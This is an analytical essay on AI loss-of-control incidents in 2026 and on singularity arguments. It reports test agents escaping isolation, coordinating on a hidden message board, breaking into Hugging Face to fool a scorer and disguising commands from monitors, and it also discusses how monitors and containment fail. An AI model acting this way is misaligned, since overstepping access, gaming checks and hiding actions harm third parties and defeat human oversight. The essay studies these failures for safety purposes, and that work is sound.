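| **Late May** | Agents meant to be isolated leave one another messages and reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. |
| **27 June** | An alert leads responders to a test run. On-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop it. |
| **4–6 July** | The agents' activity crashes a shared software service. OpenAI finds that they have administrator access to it, and rebuilds it. |
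| **7 July** | The tests resume. |
| **8 July** | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| **19–21 July** | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. It finds the connection on 20 July and discloses it the next day. |
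| **25–29 July** | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, then finds and shuts down one more version from the same family. |

Hugging Face acted much faster than OpenAI. According to Dubach, a blogger who summarised its timeline, it cut off access on 13 July, two days after the agents entered its production systems. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after that entry, and 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the shared service.

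The rebuild in early July is the most instructive failure because it looked like a successful rollback. Responders took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a clean copy, which also wiped the message board. Agents had internet access again less than two days after the new copy came online. OpenAI had restored the software but restarted models that had trained during the weeks when agents were using the first message board. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand what the board had been for, so they repaired the service without removing the source of the problem.

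#### What people could restore

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Replacing a credential makes the stolen copy useless, so that part of the damage was reversible.

Once someone has read private data, nobody can undo it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public places. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later statement from Hugging Face that limits the customer content involved to five datasets, apparently connected with the tests the agents were taking. The lasting loss was small mainly because of what the agents were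 looking for. With the same access, a person looking for secrets to sell could have done more permanent harm.

#### Why the safeguards failed

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the break-in. It monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, the instructions and software used in its public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

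Both figures come from tests run after the incident. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect something unfamiliar. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, responders traced the activity to the right test and let it continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

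Perrow's two properties fit the case well. Many separate tests relied on one service for installing software, which let supposedly independent agents combine their efforts. The attack also took under 13 hours to go from a first foothold to high-level access across several groups of Hugging Face machines. The Berkeley group would point to the decision of 27 June. Anyone on a carrier who sees a problem can halt a landing, but nobody at OpenAI stopped the run, even though people saw part of the problem in May and again in June.

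Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on another company. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tests, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Most of the effort went into finding ways to fool this scorer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

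The researchers accepted no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. They did not examine OpenAI's own response or check the claims in its report. They had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

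### Incidents that took months to surface

Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself. In other cases, nobody outside the AI company seems to have known for months:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents** | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, the public on 16 July |
| **Three organisations, by Anthropic's models** | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July |
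| **Australia's Medicare portal** | June 2026 | August | September |
| **Three companies, by Google's models** | May 2026 | Unclear | 18 September |

Anthropic found its models' breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models breached three organisations, or about one for every 47,000 runs. The tests were misconfigured, which let models reach real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the breaches dated back to April and that a harmful software package published by one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic could correct the settings for later tests, but that would not undo what the package had already done.

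In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, somebody at OpenAI knew of the access about two months after it happened, and the Australian government heard about it roughly a month later. During that month, the government could not check what the agents had reached or warn anyone affected. KTVU reports that Google disclosed its three breaches only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. People outside the company therefore depend on the developer's willingness to tell them about a breach as well as its ability to detect one.

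Sometimes officials can't even tell whose agent it is, so they don't know whom to ask to stop it. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). At the Securities and Exchange Commission they had copied public information elsewhere on the internet. At the Department of Education they had found keys for retrieving data, though they gathered only public information. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI, added that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the department's site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Transluce later reported similar attempts on a Canadian government website but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

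The delays were long compared with the 42 days responders had in the invented copying example before the number of copies grew too fast for them. These delays did less harm because none of the agents is known to have been multiplying out of reach. That depended on the agents' behavior, not on anything the responders did.

### What the companies did next

After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the main model and paused some training of models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. Under its revised rules for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof applied on 27 June, when responders let a suspicious run continue.

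On 20 September an internal model got past the limits on its internet access during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed, though OpenAI stopped the run. The company then paused training of its latest models. Condon linked the pause to the probing of government websites, while TechSpot and others, following OpenAI's incident report, linked it to the escape. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

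*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also stopped some training. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described halting external cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence for the argument. Companies under heavy commercial pressure stopped profitable work, and OpenAI described the cost and delay as significant. The companies met Bergen's first condition for reversibility, the ability to stop, at least temporarily and for their own newest models.

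But each company chose when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again. In February 2026 Anthropic had removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's later pauses show that it can stop without a pledge, but the pledge let outsiders predict that it would stop when stopping was expensive. A condition about competitors weakens that assurance most during a close race, when a company has the strongest reason to take risks.

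On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from building capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other staff would follow. Smaller research runs continued, so the delay was partial. Amodei said he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

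He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. President Trump had already rejected "putting on brakes", saying that the United States was far ahead of China. OpenAI complained that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for common standards, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and public reports of serious incidents, because voluntary measures would not bind every company. Developers who benefit from setting their own rules had reason to play down this problem, so their admission is fairly strong evidence that competition weakens discipline.

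Anthropic also introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that improves later models. This gives faults more time to appear, but past problems took much longer than 14 days to detect. OpenAI took 54 days to get from the first unintended internet access to a decisive alert, and Anthropic took about three months to find its own breaches. The waiting period will help only if monitoring has become much faster since then, or if Anthropic extends it when doubts remain.

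### Readiness for something larger

A year before the break-in, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) assessed how well governments and companies could handle a serious loss of control incident. Their study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no common framework for analysing such incidents and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on the developers, with little independent checking. They warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone noticed.

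The events of 2026 support most of this. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is now one such threshold, but it applies only within that company. RAND also recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting, and sixteen months later Amodei was still asking for a federal law to require it. The researchers worried that models might behave differently in testing and in use. OpenAI's models also behaved worse in testing, where safeguards were weaker than in the products and the models attacked real companies.

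Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, tried to supply the missing thresholds. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology in February, they adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven signs of trouble, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and a scale of warning levels:

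- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any of the signs.
- **Level 1:** the signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same sign.
- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more signs occur in one case, there is evidence of deliberate concealment, and the harm is measurable.
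- **Level 5:** control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures don't work, and there is large-scale harm with few ways to contain it.

The Hugging Face case fits this scale badly. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the victim was a real company. The agents acquired resources without permission, disguised some of their actions and coordinated with one another to evade human control, which matches three of the seven signs and most of level 4. Corrective measures eventually worked, so it was not level 5. An official who applied the scale literally could have ranked it near the bottom or near the top. The scale depends on the assumption that tests stay contained, which emergency planners can no longer make.

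The Institute also ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. The exercises revealed a large gap in knowledge about what a loss of control could involve. This matters because a government might have to decide quickly whether to order a company to disconnect a system that hospitals or banks depend on, although no incident so far has required that decision.

While responding to the incident, Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. An organisation unable to run such a model would have been slower, so safeguards against misuse can also hinder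 recovery.

### What small recoveries are evidence of

On the favourable reading, this record looks like the early history of other technologies, in which people found the faults, contained the damage and changed their practices. The agents' messages and written reasoning left extensive evidence from which investigators could reconstruct what had happened. Many agents interfered with one another's work by mistake, and some refused to help transfer private data or even obstructed the transfer. Most of the failures had familiar remedies, such as limiting permissions, separating systems and stopping a suspicious run. If this is right, the incidents taught useful lessons with little harm, and companies that apply them will be safer when models are more capable.

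Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, is much more pessimistic in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. To her, the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers had known about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She describes a path on which agents secretly establish themselves inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit more capable models, while the company delegates more of its work to those models, until the agents control its future development. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. She is unsure that people will get another warning this clear, because later groups of agents might hide better.

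Cotra's estimate is a personal impression, and the later steps are conjecture. Some readers of her essay doubted that a takeover could become possible so soon, and one asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on isolated machines. But the incident supports her concern about concealment. METR found that an agent had disguised one command as another in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. OpenAI reported that no such attempt had altered the logs its own monitors use. Cotra replies that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and could have aimed the same effort at human investigators. The favourable reading relies on evidence the agents left behind, and a system trying to avoid detection would leave less of it.

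The number of recoveries is also weaker evidence than it seems. If one incident in ten were unrecoverable, people would still recover from all ten in a set of ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This calculation assumes that the ten are a fair sample of all incidents, including future ones. They aren't, because nobody can count a loss of control that nobody has noticed, and some known cases came to light only through a retrospective review or a journalist's question.

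Recoveries from small losses of control would support the argument if the conditions that made them possible also held in larger ones. In July, Hugging Face could still run its own systems, replace its credentials and use a model from another developer. OpenAI could shut down the model responsible without shutting down anything its customers relied on. A larger incident might remove several of these advantages at once, particularly if the AI system involved also ran the services needed for the repair.

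People have already started to depend on AI for the repair. METR's investigators said they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI agents, though they distrusted the agents' judgement and could not rule out deception. Companies could rehearse an investigation without the models under suspicion to find out how serious this dependence is before a larger incident.

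## The argument that an AI singularity would escape control for good

In the incidents of 2026, investigators could still work out what the agents had done and shut them down. People who expect a singularity think this will stop being possible once AI systems improve faster than anyone can study them. In the most pessimistic version of this view, humans would lose control permanently, no matter what engineering practices they had kept up.

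### Four claims in one word

Someone who says a singularity is coming may mean that technological change will be very fast, unpredictable, uncontrollable or irreversible. These four claims are separate. Cane toads spread slowly across Australia, and researchers predicted when they would reach the Pilbara, but the government still can't remove them. A weak chess player can't predict a chess program's next move but can close the program at any time.

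In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and would transform society in ways nobody could imagine. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

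Quotations of Good often omit that condition. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends the quotation just before it. With the condition included, Good's statement leaves open whether people would control the machine, and he did not discuss whether they could go back. The condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because people who asked the machine how to control it would need a reason to trust its answer.

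Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, went much further in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" soon afterwards. He described the change as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He thought Good had not pursued the runaway's most disturbing consequence, that the machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge never asks whether people could regain control, although the end of the human era sounds final.

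Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which defines the singularity as a period when change is so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology and stop being mainly biological. That change could be permanent without anyone losing control, just as Posiva would not lose control of its repository by sealing it. Transpolitica also quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" but did not say for how long.

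The philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anyone can predict its effects. He thinks a superintelligence that wanted to escape confinement almost certainly would, but he doesn't claim that every superintelligence would want to.

In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden identifies acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence as the features that careful accounts of the singularity share. He compares the discontinuity to the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders can't see past, and calls it "a point of no return".

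In a black hole, unpredictability and irreversibility go together because not even light can get out. Nothing similar connects them in technology, though this comparison makes them look like one property. A town that bans cars from its centre may not know how shops and commuters will respond, but it can still lift the ban. Eden himself lists whether people can control AI as an open question.

| | Fast | Unpredictable | Beyond control | Irreversible |
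|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Yes | Largely | Left open | Not claimed |
| **Vinge** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suggested, not argued |
| **Kurzweil's definition** | Yes | Not claimed | Not claimed | Yes, for human life |
| **Chalmers** | Yes | Not part of his definition | If a superintelligence wants to escape | Not claimed |
| **Eden** | Yes | Yes | Left open | By comparison with a black hole |

Only Vinge comes close to asserting all four, and he gives no argument that the loss would be permanent.

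### The argument step by step

A complete argument for a permanent loss of control needs five premises:

1. AI systems do the work of building better AI systems.
2. This feedback loop speeds up.
3. People become too slow or too weak to correct the systems.
4. The systems resist correction.
5. No way of regaining control stays open.

Premises 1 and 2 describe an intelligence explosion. Premises 3 and 4 add that it would lead to a loss of control, and only premise 5 adds that this loss would be permanent.

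Someone can find each premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 77 per cent. The total risk of losing control for good could be higher, because control could also be lost in other ways, such as gradual disempowerment, which needs neither an intelligence explosion nor a system that resists.

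### Whether the feedback loop would speed up

Chalmers sets out the case for the loop. He uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for those more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for those as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He expects people to progress from AI to AI+ because they can usually improve a method of building software once they have one. He argues that AI+ would then lead to AI++ because each generation could build a more intelligent successor.

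Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning that a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop could prevent it. The AI systems might also decide to stop, perhaps because creating successors was not in their interests. He allows centuries for the first human-level AI and decades for each later step, so his argument doesn't depend on sudden change.

The argument depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on, intelligence keeps growing but never exceeds 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, or about 1.21 times its starting level.

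Faster computers could also speed up the design of even faster ones. Chalmers recounts an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose the designers are computer programs that need two years of work to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the programs now run twice as fast, and the next takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + …, so computers would become infinitely fast within four years. That is physically impossible, but Chalmers thinks the human brain is unlikely to be close to the physical limits, so speed could still increase a great deal.

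The philosopher David Thorstad disputes these growth assumptions in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He points out that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but economists have estimated that by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also notes that in games such as chess, performance has tended to rise roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

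AI could supply the growing effort, because a company can copy a good AI researcher but not a good human one. But each copy needs chips, and so do its experiments. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 60 for the researchers' own work and 40 for experiments on computers the company can't speed up. AI that does the researchers' work ten times faster cuts the project to 6 + 40 = 46 days. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so it can never go more than 2.5 times as fast. To escape this limit, AI would have to speed up the experiments or reduce the number needed. It might do both, since good researchers waste fewer experiments than bad ones.

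Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, as with Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person could not have. But Turing also worked at the right time and among others with similar ideas, which weakens the example. Chalmers also says that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects.

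That reply matters more for control than the dispute about superintelligence. Even if Thorstad is right, people might still be unable to control AI that was somewhat more capable than its supervisors and much faster. His objections therefore weaken the case for an intelligence explosion without showing that people would stay in control.

### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and the estimate relies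 on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

These shares are weaker evidence of faster research than they seem. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The share of code is even weaker evidence, because writing code is only one part of research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

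Both companies are rating products they sell. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) provides an independent check, though only on two cases. AI agents received unpublished research questions and did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Judging which results are worth having may therefore be harder to automate than producing them.

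There is also little sign so far that the loop is speeding up overall progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI ability. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is much faster than before 2024, but the rate has stayed about the same while the share of research led by Claude has jumped. The index may lag, because research done in August affects only models released later.

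Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026) covered a paper by more than 20 researchers. They wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such extrapolations assume that none of the bottlenecks gets worse.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for telling a singularity from continuous change:

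- **Forecasting:** do simple trends still predict how well AI systems perform?
- **Self-improvement:** do AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight?
- **Governance:** do audits and incident reports reduce harm, or does harm grow faster than oversight?
- **Resources:** do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
- **Absorption:** do labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or does change overwhelm them within months?

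Masoud Makrehchi, a computer engineer, thinks most current uses of AI fit the pattern of continuous change, though he does not rule out a break. The laboratories' figures don't yet show a singularity by his self-improvement test, because people still supervise the work. But the test could give a false sense of safety, because a company might keep a supervisor who approves everything, and the loop would count as supervised although nobody was controlling it.

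The tests also address only some of the five premises. The tests for forecasting, self-improvement and resources concern the feedback loop, as do the companies' figures. The tests for governance and absorption concern whether people can keep up. None of the tests can show whether a system would resist correction, or whether people could regain control after losing it. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about resistance, since agents disguised commands and evaded limits, but people regained control each time.

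### Whether control is impossible

Some writers argue that nobody needs to wait for evidence, because people could never control a sufficiently capable AI. Vinge imagines a prisoner who is confined to a house and thinks a million times faster than the jailers. While a jailer spent one minute reading a message, the prisoner would have the equivalent of almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge thinks the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

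The people confining the AI would still have an advantage he doesn't mention. They control what it can do and can take as long as they like to decide. Thinking fast gains the AI little if every action has to wait for a slow approval. But people would want answers from it, and each answer they acted on would let it affect the world.

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about AI in a simulated world. He describes a "leakproof singularity", in which people watch AI systems develop inside a simulation before giving them access to anything else. People must observe the systems to learn anything from them, but observing them lets information out. The systems could also persuade people to release them, for instance by promising to cure diseases. To reduce that risk, Chalmers would keep information about people out of the simulation, so that the systems could not study human psychology.

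Developers have already given up the precaution of isolating AI systems from the outside world, since they train their models on enormous amounts of human writing and connect them to the internet. Chalmers recommends keeping early systems in simulated worlds, even if this would not contain a superintelligence, because people could learn something from watching the systems.

#### A proof from computer science

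In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues use a theorem about computers. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly say, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. This is called the halting problem. The proof about containment has four steps:

1. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker that can say whether any given program would ever harm people.
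2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, harms people.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes and does no harm if T runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. No program can do that in every case, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. It doesn't show that people can't control a particular AI system. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that prints the date and stops will clearly finish.

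A checker can also make mistakes, as long as they are safe ones. Linux lets users load small programs into its core, but it first checks them and rejects any that it can't show will finish. It rejects some harmless programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. People can also limit a program without predicting what it would do. For example, a timer can stop any program still running after an hour, whether or not it would eventually have finished.

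The proof also does not depend on intelligence. The program it uses is unintelligent, and the same reasoning applies to ordinary computers, which people control well enough to run banks and airports. If the proof showed that nobody could contain a superintelligence, it would also show that nobody could contain those computers.

The result does rule out a universal test for dangerous software. A checker could err on the side of safety by refusing any program not proven harmless, but it would then refuse any large neural network acting in the open world, because nobody can currently provide that proof. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a system clearly less able than one without them, so competition would lead people to build the more dangerous kind.

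#### A wider case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collects arguments from many fields to show that people can't fully control advanced AI. He notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before trying to solve it, but nobody has shown that this one is, even in principle. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI, and he thinks complete safety is necessary when humanity's existence is at stake.

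One of his arguments is that no machine can follow every order. A perfectly obedient machine can't comply with an order to disobey, because disobeying would itself be obeying. But under Chin and colleagues' definition, control means reaching plausibly attainable goals, which excludes goals that contradict themselves.

Yampolskiy chooses to analyze the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He is right that a solution to the hardest case would also work for easier ones, but a proof that nobody can control the hardest case would not settle the question for the many systems between a tic-tac-toe program and a self-improving superintelligence. He also predicts that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but people could decide not to build such a system.

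Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety also fails a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss just as it fails one with a 50 per cent chance, though the difference matters. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for proof, but his case about the systems people are likely to build next rests mostly on that feeling. It is still a serious warning, because people are building more capable systems without a known way to control them.

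### From uncontrollable to irreversible

A proof that people would lose control would not show that they could never regain it. The proof about containment does not cover what happens after a program does harm, and Vinge's story of the prisoner ends with the escape. To make the loss permanent, the system would have to keep blocking all four ways of regaining control, which means defeating later attempts as well as the first and maintaining itself without human help.

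Superintelligence makes permanent loss of control more plausible than weaker AI would. A system that could outwit its operators could probably also outwit people who tried to rebuild elsewhere, and it might learn to run its own power stations and chip factories. This is the best reason to link a singularity to permanent loss of control, but it depends on the system continuing to work against people, or at least to seek resources that they need.

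The argument depends heavily on the premise about resistance. Someone playing against a chess grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result, because the grandmaster is trying to win. Without opposed aims, they couldn't make that prediction. Aims can be opposed without hatred. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he doesn't expect people to survive alongside it in the long run.

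Chalmers also considers that if Immanuel Kant was right that full rationality brings morality with it, an intelligence explosion might also be a "morality explosion", and a superintelligence might choose to give people back their control. He leans towards David Hume's view that a rational being can have any values, but he isn't certain, and it wouldn't be sensible to rely on either view.

The loop itself could also keep the loss of control from being permanent. Chalmers warns that a good system's values might not survive many generations of successors, because any generation could make a mistake. The same is true of bad values. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each new generation had an independent 5 per cent chance of being willing to return control. Over 49 generations, the chance of at least one such generation is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or about 92 per cent. A system that cared about its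 aims would try hard to pass them on, so the real chance might be far lower. Still, anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why harmful aims would survive the process better than helpful ones.

The claim that nobody can predict the world after a singularity raises a similar difficulty. If it were strictly true, nobody could predict that people would stay powerless in that world. Transpolitica answers this kind of objection with the example of a bomb whose trigger depends on random radioactive decay. Nobody can say when the bomb will explode, but everyone knows the result will be devastating. The example shows that people can be confident about an outcome while uncertain about the details, but they are confident about bombs because they have seen them explode, and nobody has seen a superintelligence.

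Makrehchi looks to history instead and finds no example of a true singularity. He considers writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Some of these changes were violent, but he thinks institutions eventually absorbed each of them. These cases are good evidence that societies can adapt to fast and unpredictable change.

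The historical record is less reassuring about permanent loss of control. European conquest and disease destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, and their rulers never regained power. World institutions adapted to the Columbian Exchange, but the people who had lost the most mostly did not control those institutions afterwards. If humanity as a whole lost control to AI, the institutions that adapted might likewise not be human ones. None of these historical changes involved anything more intelligent than people, so they can't show how a contest with a more intelligent AI would end.

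### Not building it

If people could not regain control after a singularity, prevention would be the only protection. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people should not build superhuman general-purpose AI at all. He calls such AI "inherently uncontrollable" and asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. But people can sometimes control things they don't understand or can't predict. Breton boatbuilders could not explain why their hulls worked, and people can switch off a chess program whose moves they can't predict. Aguirre's argument is stronger when he adds that the system would have goals of its own and greater abilities than the people trying to stop it.

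He locates the danger in the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable but avoids combining all three. To enforce this, governments would take four steps:

- They would keep account of the computing power that companies use to train and run AI.
- They would set hard limits on that computing power.
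- They would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm.
- They would demand guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone built the most dangerous systems.

Aguirre thinks limits on computing power are practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and governments could require those chips to include security features. The limits would directly constrain the feedback loop by restricting both training and the number of AI systems a company could run as researchers. They would become less effective if better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering them.

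Vinge thought it was hopeless to try to prevent the singularity. He wrote that even if every government feared it, progress would continue, because a ban would only ensure that somebody else reached it first. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it. Aguirre accepts that political will is what is missing. But Vinge's reasoning applies to a ban that only some countries observe, and it does not show that countries could never agree on a ban and check that others complied.

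Governments could lift a limit on computing power within a year if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligent systems, but nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped for good. Aguirre thinks people may eventually choose to build more powerful systems, and he wants humanity as a whole to make that "momentous and irreversible decision". Waiting can also cause permanent losses, as Sunstein observed, so the case for it is strongest if people use the time to find out whether they could control such systems.
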